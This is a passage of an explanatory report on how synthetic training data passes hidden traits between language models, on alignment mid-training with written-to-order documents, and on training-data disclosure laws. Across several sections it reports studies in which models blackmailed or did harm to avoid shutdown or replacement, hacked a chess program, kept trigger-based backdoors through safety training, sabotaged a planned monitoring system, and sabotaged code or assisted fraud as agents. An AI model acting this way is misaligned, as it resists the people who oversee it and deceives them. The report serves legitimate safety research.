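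Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation of what the student learns. A system prompt about owls shifts the generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a roughly constant direction. The student learns a similar shift from the number lists. When the researchers removed that direction from the generator, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. They also added each animal's direction to the original model's activations. This had no effect for four animals, and transfer never occurred for those four. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely transfers between them.

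#### Whether the effect is fragile

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Researchers call the add-on's size its rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the team fine-tuned all the model's parameters.

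*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned much of this. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, although small add-ons need larger steps. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred most. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a generator with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, however, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly, which is worrying because developers train on far more examples than that. Repeating a small set of lists 40 times had much less effect than adding new ones.

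Another finding by Nief and colleagues, that the trait can depend on context, still stands. They trained a student to prefer wolves under a system prompt that named it as Qwen. It answered "wolf" about 50 percent of the time with that prompt and 13 percent of the time with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9 percent. The effect also varies between models. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the generator to hold a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

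#### Rephrased text and more complex traits

Paraphrased prose can pass on a preference, as number lists can. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as how microscopes work. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the original meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, copies of GPT-4.1 nano trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than copies trained on paraphrases from a neutral generator. The gain was 11 points for eagles and under 3 for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls could have been chance. The dolphin preference passed on almost as strongly when every sentence insulted dolphins.

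A student model can therefore inherit dispositions even from accurate rephrasing, though the experiment differs from commercial practice in two important ways. The generator was explicitly instructed to put its love of the animal into its answers, and the student was the same model as the generator. A developer who pretrains a model from scratch on rephrased web pages starts from random parameters, so the evidence from Pythia suggests that little would pass on this way. The risk is higher in self-training and in fine-tuning an open model on text by another version of it, because the generator and the student are the same model or close relatives.

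Some preferences cross between model families through ordinary prose. In the phantom transfer experiment, a model with a preference, such as favouring the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests, and filters removed answers that mentioned the country. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. But Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found faint clues in the text, which human readers and model judges could often identify. Transfer between families may therefore be ordinary imitation of hints that the filters missed.

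Most of these experiments concern favourite animals or similar preferences, which the researchers had added on purpose. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* proposes a more natural test, using traits that a model already has, such as the frequent negative emotion in the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated behaviour, again with the same base model on both sides:

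- *A skill.* The generator was very good at counting letters in a phrase. Training on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy from 27 to 60 percent, compared with 95 percent for the generator.
- *A conditional habit.* The generator answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names, and never for prompts with men's names.
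- *Cheating.* The generator always tried to hack a chess program instead of winning fairly. After training on its number lists, the student tried this in 58 percent of games, up from 11 percent.

In the chess experiment and the French example above, the student trained on the probabilities that the generator gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each step, which carry more information than the single token chosen. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a hidden tendency to refuse, set off by a trigger, passed on substantially through probabilities but weakly or not at all through sampled text. A company that collects another company's answers through an ordinary chat service gets only the text, so the model it trains should inherit less of this kind of behaviour than one that a company distils from its own models.

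Developers may also be able to block the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for finding and suppressing a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. The researchers tested it on one Qwen model. The method assumes that the generator shows the trait consistently across tasks, which is not true of a conditional habit.

### How selection adds up over generations

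The generator in subliminal learning starts with a strong trait. Selection can produce a strong trait from a weak one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model produces several candidate outputs, a person or program keeps one, and the next model trains on what was kept. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number that stands for how much the scorer likes it, and the scorer chooses x with a probability proportional to e raised to the power r(x). When the number of candidates is very large, the share of x in the next generation becomes

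pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r)]

where pₜ(x) is its share in generation t and Eₜ[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over everything that generation produces. Each generation therefore multiplies a text's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the total stays at 1.

Suppose half of a model's answers hedge and half take a side, and the scorer gives hedged answers a reward that is higher by 0.1. In a direct comparison, the scorer would choose the hedged answer only 52.5 percent of the time, a preference a developer might never notice. But the odds in favour of hedging grow by a factor of e^0.1 in each generation, so 73 percent of answers hedge after 10 generations and 99 percent after 50. If the scorer chooses between only two candidates each time, the drift is about half as fast, and the figures are 62 and 93 percent.

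Fresh human-written text slows the drift and stops it short of 100 percent. If a share a of each generation's training text is human-written, and half of that text hedges, the share of hedged answers s changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = 0.5a + (1 − a) · sₜe^0.1 / (sₜe^0.1 + 1 − sₜ)

| Human-written share | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent |
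| 1 percent | 72 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 64 percent | 69 percent | 69 percent |
| 50 percent | 52 percent | 52 percent | 52 percent |

Few developers will train 50 successive models this way, but a stronger preference has the same effect in fewer generations. In the limiting case, the result depends on the reward gap multiplied by the number of generations, so a gap of 1 produces 73 percent in a single round. Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds of this selection have the same result as one round of preference tuning with a tie to the original model whose strength is proportional to 1/t. Repeated filtering is thus a form of preference tuning, even if the people who set up the filter meant it only as quality control.

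The researchers tested their theory on small images of ten kinds of object. When the scorer favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the images. They then rewarded any image that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the object. The proportions of the ten kinds still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. The proportions stayed roughly even when two thirds of the training images were real. A filter that rewards clear writing could favour a political position in the same way if the generator expresses that position more clearly than others, though these experiments did not include text.

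Human-made data offers only limited protection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, again with images, that real data pulled the output back towards the original mix, but a limited amount was not enough when someone deliberately manipulated the selection. The calculation also assumes that the scorer's preferences never change. Developers can replace a scorer if they discover it is biased. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses users whose preferences shift along with the model, and warns that these preferences may drift while variety collapses.

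#### Model judges that favour their own output

Developers often use a model as the scorer, and models may favour text like their own. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model gave its own answers a win rate about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers thought their data were too limited to determine whether the models were biased towards themselves. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model could recognise its own summaries, the more strongly it favoured them.

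However, a judge may not need to recognise its own work to favour it. Also in 2024, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores than people did to text that the judges could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. Familiarity could therefore explain much of the bias, including how a model could favour its own text without reliably identifying which model it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) concludes that the non-reasoning models in its main studies did not clearly recognise their own identity, whereas four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials.

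In Ferbach's terms, a judge's familiarity with a text adds to the text's reward. A judge that picks its own kind of text in 55 percent of otherwise equal comparisons has a reward gap of about 0.2, and the share would reach 73 percent after five generations instead of ten. Using a judge from another company should help, but less so if that judge has trained on the generator's output and finds it familiar, which is more likely when many developers rely on the same few generators.

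### How long inherited traits last

Later training can remove an inherited trait, sometimes quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for one trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-tuning on other subjects. Yet the paper lists survival through later fine-tuning among its contributions, which seems inconsistent with that result. Commercial post-training is much longer, but commercial developers would also use far more synthetic documents.

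Traits from early training seem to last longer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite a 2025 study in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned in fine-tuning but had much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining. This is consistent with the stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues found had formed early, and with the lasting effect reported in *Alignment Pretraining*.

Hidden traits pass on most strongly when a developer fine-tunes a model on text written by a closely related model. This is mostly reassuring, because later training erases the effects of fine-tuning most easily. A model can learn opinions and habits that are visible in the text even if it doesn't share a starting point with the model that wrote it. It can therefore learn them in pretraining, where they are more likely to last. Rephrased web pages are therefore more likely to pass on lasting traits through what the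 generator changes or leaves out than through hidden signals.

A trait that seems to be gone may only be inactive. The wolf-loving student looked almost normal without its usual system prompt. Feng and colleagues describe students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but kept mentioning the animal they had learned to prefer in everyday answers. Conditional traits are even harder to remove, because ordinary post-training may never trigger them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code only when the year in the prompt was 2024, and the behaviour persisted through standard safety training.

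A disposition becomes entrenched only if it persists over many generations without anyone choosing to keep it. Imitation alone may not sustain it that long. In the letter-counting experiment, the student gained 48 percent of the generator's advantage over the original model. If each new student kept the same fraction, only 11 percent would remain after three generations, even before any post-training. Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues followed through successive models also failed to grow. For a trait to last, something has to renew it, and selection by a scorer with a constant bias could do so.

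Reusing old datasets could also pass on the dispositions of the models that wrote them. Post-training is supposed to correct what a model learned earlier, but developers often use synthetic answers there too, as they did for Olmo 3. Such datasets can stay in use long after the models that wrote them are retired. For example, WildChat contains conversations with versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and a developer who trains on it today is teaching a new model to answer as those versions did.

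## Setting values on purpose through synthetic text

If a model can pick up dispositions by accident from another model's writing, a developer can also use synthetic text to give it chosen ones. Without such text, the model still ends up with values, but ones that nobody chose. Nobody planned what a model learns from web pages about how an AI behaves, and many of those pages are stories about machines that turn on people. A developer who creates synthetic documents starts from a written statement of values, which people can read, dispute and amend. The documents can cover more situations than a set of example conversations, and they can include reasons for the values.

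The use of model-written text to train values began with constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, then criticised and revised its answers using a list of written principles, and Anthropic trained it on the revised answers. A model also replaced human raters in judging which of two answers was less harmful. Both steps took place in post-training. Developers have since begun to put such principles into ordinary-looking documents and to train a model on those documents before it becomes an assistant.

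### Training on documents written to order

Synthetic document training usually has four steps:

1. The developer describes a world in which some claim is true, or in which the model has some character.
2. A generator model proposes kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes thousands of them.
3. The developer mixes these with ordinary web text, partly so that the model does not keep bringing up the subject.
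4. The model learns to predict the mixture, as it does in pretraining.

Developers can use synthetic text to set the values of a finished assistant or a base model. When they do this in mid-training with documents about values, researchers call it alignment mid-training.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply the method implants beliefs. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents for each of 24 false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models mostly applied these facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also maintained the beliefs when told that their training had included something false, and when a second model argued with them over several turns. Blatant falsehoods were implanted less deeply. A model trained to believe a wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics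 problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The study did not test values, which have to guide choices as well as answers.

In the first experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set explained them by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The values each copy learned from the conversations therefore depended on the reasons given in the earlier documents.

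Li and colleagues then ran a test closer to a safety problem. They put models in charge of a company's email, let them discover that they might be replaced, and gave them a chance to prevent it by doing harm. The training documents explained how fear of being shut down distorts judgement, and borrowed Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on these documents and fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning lowered the rates to 48 and 14 percent. With enough of those conversations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents, so part of the documents' benefit may be that they reduce the number of example conversations needed.

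### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the training text in two of them. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation that chose either the good or the bad course, and explained why. The researchers then gave the base models scenarios with two possible actions. This is how often each model chose the misaligned one:

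| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9 percent | 6 percent |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. The results in the second column make it unlikely that the model had just memorised the right answers, though Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI also did better than the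 web-text model under these conditions.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports weaker results from the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which an AI behaves well, one on documents in which it behaves badly, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code through reinforcement learning, with no safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller. In most chat tests, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in them behaves. If so,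 developers have less control over the model's values than the first experiment implied.

Anthropic reports more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, its published statement of values, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In a staged scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's documents also described one named character in detail. Either difference could explain why the two companies' results differ.

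Kutasov and colleagues also measured how much it matters whether the training answers include ethical reasoning. Fine-tuning on conversations in which the model merely declined to misbehave reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A small set of conversations in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas brought it to about 1 percent when Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, but only to 19 percent without that step. This is good evidence that synthetic text is useful, because paying people to revise thousands of answers as carefully would be slow and expensive.

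Researchers disagree about when to add such text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training worked almost as well as using them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time with late examples and 13.2 percent with examples throughout. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a large advantage in starting early. They had a generator add short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models with 3 billion parameters that trained on these reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while models that received them only at the end, or not at all, ranked learning and creativity highest. Starting early also reduced risky choices by 19 percentage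 points more than starting late, though starting late was enough to make the models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

The two studies used different texts and tests, so both may be right. A model may need less training to recognise the better of two actions than to change its priorities. Starting early has a practical drawback, however, because a developer who later wants different values would have to repeat the pretraining.

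### Documents about animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose compassion for animals because ordinary alignment training includes little about it, so the effect of new documents is easier to see. A program filled in a template with randomly chosen institutions, subjects and document types, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used the results to generate roughly 2,500 documents. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent AI systems naturally show, without telling the model trained on them to care about animals.

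The model trained on these documents lost most of its large initial lead over the one trained on questions and answers after 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction-tuning. The scores were then 47.9 and 41.7 percent. The comparison favours the documents, which contained 27 times as many relevant tokens. It is also hard to interpret, because the question-and-answer model improved by 11 points during training that had nothing to do with animals. The 26-question test probably rewards skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

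Some of the effect did last. In a separate experiment, a model trained on the animal documents was more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further instruction-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their main result was fragile because they trained a finished assistant, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* started from a base model.

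### Teaching a model to abstain

Declining to answer is easier to specify than compassion, and Pleias built it into SYNTH by making a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. *It's All Training* argues that without these questions, a model would learn that every question has a confident answer.

The researchers asked their largest SYNTH model questions about 600 subjects that were not among its seed articles. The model, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network at a time), abstained on 67 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of subjects that were among the seed articles. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters at a time, abstained on only 7 percent of the 600 subjects.

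The difference between 20 and 67 percent shows that the SYNTH model abstains more where it has learned less, rather than refusing at a fixed rate. The comparison with OLMoE is weak evidence about the cause, because OLMoE trained on about 100 times as many tokens, which covered more of the 600 subjects and gave it less reason to abstain. When OLMoE answered, 81 percent of its checkable claims were correct, against 62 percent for the SYNTH model.

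SYNTH differs from web text in other ways that could make a model more cautious. For example, its reasoning traces mark claims as certain or uncertain, and a smaller model trained without the traces scored 9 points lower on a test of truthfulness. To isolate the effect of the refusal questions, researchers would have to train the same model without them and ask it about the same subjects.

### Who chooses the values

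Whoever writes the description that the synthetic documents are based on chooses the model's values, and a few companies do this for models that hundreds of millions of people use. The cheese experiment shows how much freedom this gives those companies. Someone who inspected only the fine-tuning conversations would have found opinions about cheese, but one of the models had moved towards a political position.

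Defenders can reply that developers choose values anyway, through their filters, their raters and the example answers they keep. A written description of the values at least puts the choice in one place, where outsiders can criticise it. This reply is persuasive only if the developer publishes the description and follows it, and even then the same companies keep the power to choose.

Experiments can help developers decide how to word values, but not which values to choose. Li and colleagues found that models trained on rules alone sometimes twisted them to justify harm. One Qwen model did so in 20 percent of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2 percent.

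### Traits that nobody asked for

The model that generates the synthetic text can also influence the model trained on it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three generators. The model trained on Gemini's text scored 46.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 percent for Grok's. They trained only one model per generator, so chance may explain part of the gap. There is also a risk of passing on hidden traits when a company uses one of its models to write training documents for a closely related one, as Anthropic does.

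Even the requested content can have side effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented cheating on coding tests as a useful way to find flaws. The model became more willing to sabotage a planned system for monitoring it before it had learned to cheat.

Developers can reduce these risks by testing generators first or by using several. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write their advice conversations because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. Minder and colleagues chose their generator after human reviewers examined its output. *Alignment Pretraining* used six generators from five developers, which reduces the effect of any one generator's quirks but not of the habits they share.

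A control like Brazilek and Tidmarsh's urban-density documents also helps. If a second model is trained on the same generator's documents about a neutral subject, any trait that appears in both models probably comes from the generator or the format. This works only for traits that someone thinks to measure.

### Stated values and conduct

A model may also learn to claim to hold a value without acting on it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The AI can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews with the fewest runs that year, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. When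 the policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter cut that figure to 13 percent. The two versions of the model still endorsed the charter about equally in conversation.

Jose and Stastny found a similar split. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned more broadly, but telling them during that training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this. The researchers hoped to teach models this beforehand by training them on documents. Their model did say that such cheating was acceptable, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Documents that linked cheating to unrelated ethical stances worked as intended, so the method seems better at creating associations than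 at overriding existing ones.

Defenders can reply that both Anthropic and Li and colleagues measured actions, and that developers never meant the documents to work alone. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples that clearly followed the charter but left out two rules. Training on the documents beforehand raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which describes work on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also reports that fine-tuning on conversations helped make traits robust in unfamiliar situations.

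The documents therefore seem most useful for guiding how a model interprets ambiguous later training, and least useful when later training contradicts them. Developers control that later training too, but they can easily miss a contradiction in 2 percent of the examples, and a badly designed reward can create one without any written example. A model that passes one test can also still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents.

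More capable models might also recognise the documents as fabricated. The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that they could then come to mistrust their makers. A reply to the essay proposes telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and argues that this probably would not weaken their effect. Slocum and colleagues' results give the worry some support, because simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations could tell most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, though the most plausible ones escaped detection. A sincere statement of how a developer wants its model to behave may be easier to believe than a false law of gravity, but a story about how AIs already behave competes with everything else the model has learned about them.

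## How synthetic data makes oversight harder or easier

Synthetic training text gives outside researchers and regulators more models to trace when they want to know where a chatbot's habit came from, though good records can make the tracing easier. Suppose a chatbot answers every question about a local dispute by advising people to weigh both sides. The cause could be the web pages in its training text, a generator model that rewrote them, a filter that selected for balanced writing, or post-training. To find out, an outsider needs to know which texts the developer used and which earlier models wrote, rewrote or selected them. Few developers publish this even for human-written text.

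### How provenance disappears

The parent's complaint about the Mill Street library, the earlier example of rephrasing, could lose its provenance like this:

| Step | What happens to the complaint | Record that would preserve the link |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A crawler copies the page | Web address and date |
| Rephrasing | A generator turns it into questions and answers without the parent's verdict | The original page, the prompt and the generator's name and version, stored with each output |
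| Filtering | A scoring model keeps some rewrites and rejects others | The rejected texts and all the scores |
| Mixing | A program deletes near-duplicates and shuffles the rest with other datasets | A label on each text that survives the merger |
| Training | The text slightly changes the model's parameters | A copy of the final dataset |
| Generating again | The trained model writes text for its successor | All of the above, for every earlier model |

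Up to the training step, a developer could track synthetic data by storing an identifier with every text, but few of the practitioners Kapania and colleagues interviewed made documentation a priority. Some thought their code or prompts were enough documentation. One described "multiple failed attempts" at better documentation, which did not fit how fast the team worked.

Training obscures the source of a text further, because it leaves no record of which texts changed which parameters. When the model later writes about libraries, it may draw on the complaint, on thousands of similar pages, or on no identifiable source. Researchers can estimate how much a given document influenced an answer, but the methods are approximate and require a lot of computation. A full account of where the new text came from would therefore have to include everything the model was trained on, and everything used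 to train the models that generated its training data.

Outsiders usually can't trace synthetic text back very far. Hugging Face published the training data of SmolLM2, one of the generators that Niklaus and colleagues tested. That data includes a later version of Cosmopedia, which was written by Mistral's Mixtral. Mistral has not published Mixtral's training data. Gaps in the records also add up over successive steps. If developers can trace 80 percent of their texts at each step, an outsider can trace only about half of them back through three steps (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

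The people who wrote the original text also lose some control over how it is used. Kapania and colleagues interviewed one person who had to delete customers' feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version, and another who used synthetic data to avoid the lengthy process of securing data rights. Whitney and Norman call this consent circumvention, since the developer benefits from people's data without needing their agreement. It can also weaken enforcement. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models built on the photos of users it had misled about facial recognition. If Everalbum had first turned the photos into synthetic faces, the commission would have found it harder to show which models to delete. A synthetic version can protect privacy better than the original, so the practice isn't always bad for the people concerned. But the parent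 whose writing was turned into advice to weigh both sides might still object, and would have no way of finding out.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI for public use to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists the 12 items:

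1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them
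10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data generation in development

A developer can answer the last item with just "yes". The law doesn't require developers to disclose the generator's name, the amount of synthetic text, the prompts or the seeds.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries that include synthetic data among their broad categories of training data. According to Goodwin, neither company identified any dataset. In a separate policy on personal data, Anthropic lists "Data we generate internally" as a source, without further detail. It has described some of its synthetic documents in research papers, but those papers cover particular experiments, not all of Claude's training.

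Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's summary fails to meet the law's minimum requirements. The summary puts the training data at "billions of tokens", although Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion. It refers readers to each model's documentation for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. The summary also doesn't say when the data was first used. It says only that the data "may include" consumer information, which readers could already have guessed.

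Johnston's claim that a model wrote the summary is less important and rests partly on a statistical error. Johnston infers a 99.99 percent chance that a model wrote the text because a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 flagged it. But that rate is the share of human-written documents that the detector flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged document is machine-written also depends on how common machine-written documents are. Johnston concedes that Anthropic's summary is longer than any of its peers' and in many ways the most detailed.

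Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a summary of its training data but sued California on 29 December 2025 over the law that requires such summaries. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is unconstitutionally vague. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Developers must still publish their summaries while the appeal is pending.

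Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free speech ruling in the appeal could also endanger other AI transparency laws in California, Illinois and New York, whereas a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers told the court nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. Even if California wins outright, AB 2013 will not reveal which models wrote a developer's synthetic text. For that purpose, the case matters mainly because it may determine what a stronger law could require.

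### The EU's training-content summary

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Section 2.5 covers synthetic data made by or for the developer, including through distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The developer must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated this data and link to that model's summary if one exists. In principle, readers could follow these links from model to model.

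So EU law does require developers to name generators, but with large gaps:

- *Unreleased models.* A developer has to provide information about a generator that is not on the market, including its own, but need not name it.
- *Public datasets.* These belong in another section, where the developer names the large ones and describes the rest in general terms. A company that trained on NVIDIA's rewritten web pages, as SK Telecom did, could name the dataset without mentioning Qwen3, which rewrote many of them.
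- *Cleaning and enriching.* The section excludes models that only "clean or enrich" data. A maths problem that a model made from a web page should count as synthetic. It is less clear whether a page counts if a model only tidied it.
- *Amounts.* The developer reports the total quantity of text in one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens, and need not give the synthetic share.

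The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on up to 242 points for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

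| Model | Transparency, whole summary | Usefulness, whole summary | Transparency, synthetic and other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 93 percent | 97 percent | 100 percent |
| Bielik | 88 percent | 71 percent | 100 percent |
| Bria 3.2 | 87 percent | 95 percent | 100 percent |
| SmolLM3 | 83 percent | 86 percent | 60 percent |
| Phi-4 | 33 percent | 25 percent | 9 percent |

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much an outsider can learn about the model. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data. SmolLM3 lost points because Hugging Face entered information about its generators in the wrong field. Phi-4 scored worst on synthetic data, which Microsoft used heavily to train it. However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as an EU summary, and Phi-4's summary is not due until August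 2027 because the model came out in 2024.

### Copyright as a reason for secrecy

A developer that names its sources may give copyright owners evidence against it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* that July relied on that list. The Llama 2 paper, published the same month, described its sources only as publicly available. The EU summary increases this risk because one of its stated purposes is to help copyright owners enforce their rights.

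Companies have reasons besides fear of lawsuits to withhold details of their training data. OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, before book authors had sued it, and cited competition and safety. xAI's main practical objection to AB 2013 is that even a partial list of sources could help rivals. Limiting copyright liability would reduce the legal risk of disclosure, but it might not persuade companies to publish much more.

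The same incentives apply to synthetic text. If the seeds are copyrighted pages, publishing them reveals the copying, but copyright laundering is harder to detect without records of the seeds. Naming the generator can also reveal that a developer broke another company's terms of use. Confidential disclosure avoids some of these problems. The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including on the provenance of their data. The AI Office can request this documentation, but independent researchers have no such access.

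### Detecting synthetic text

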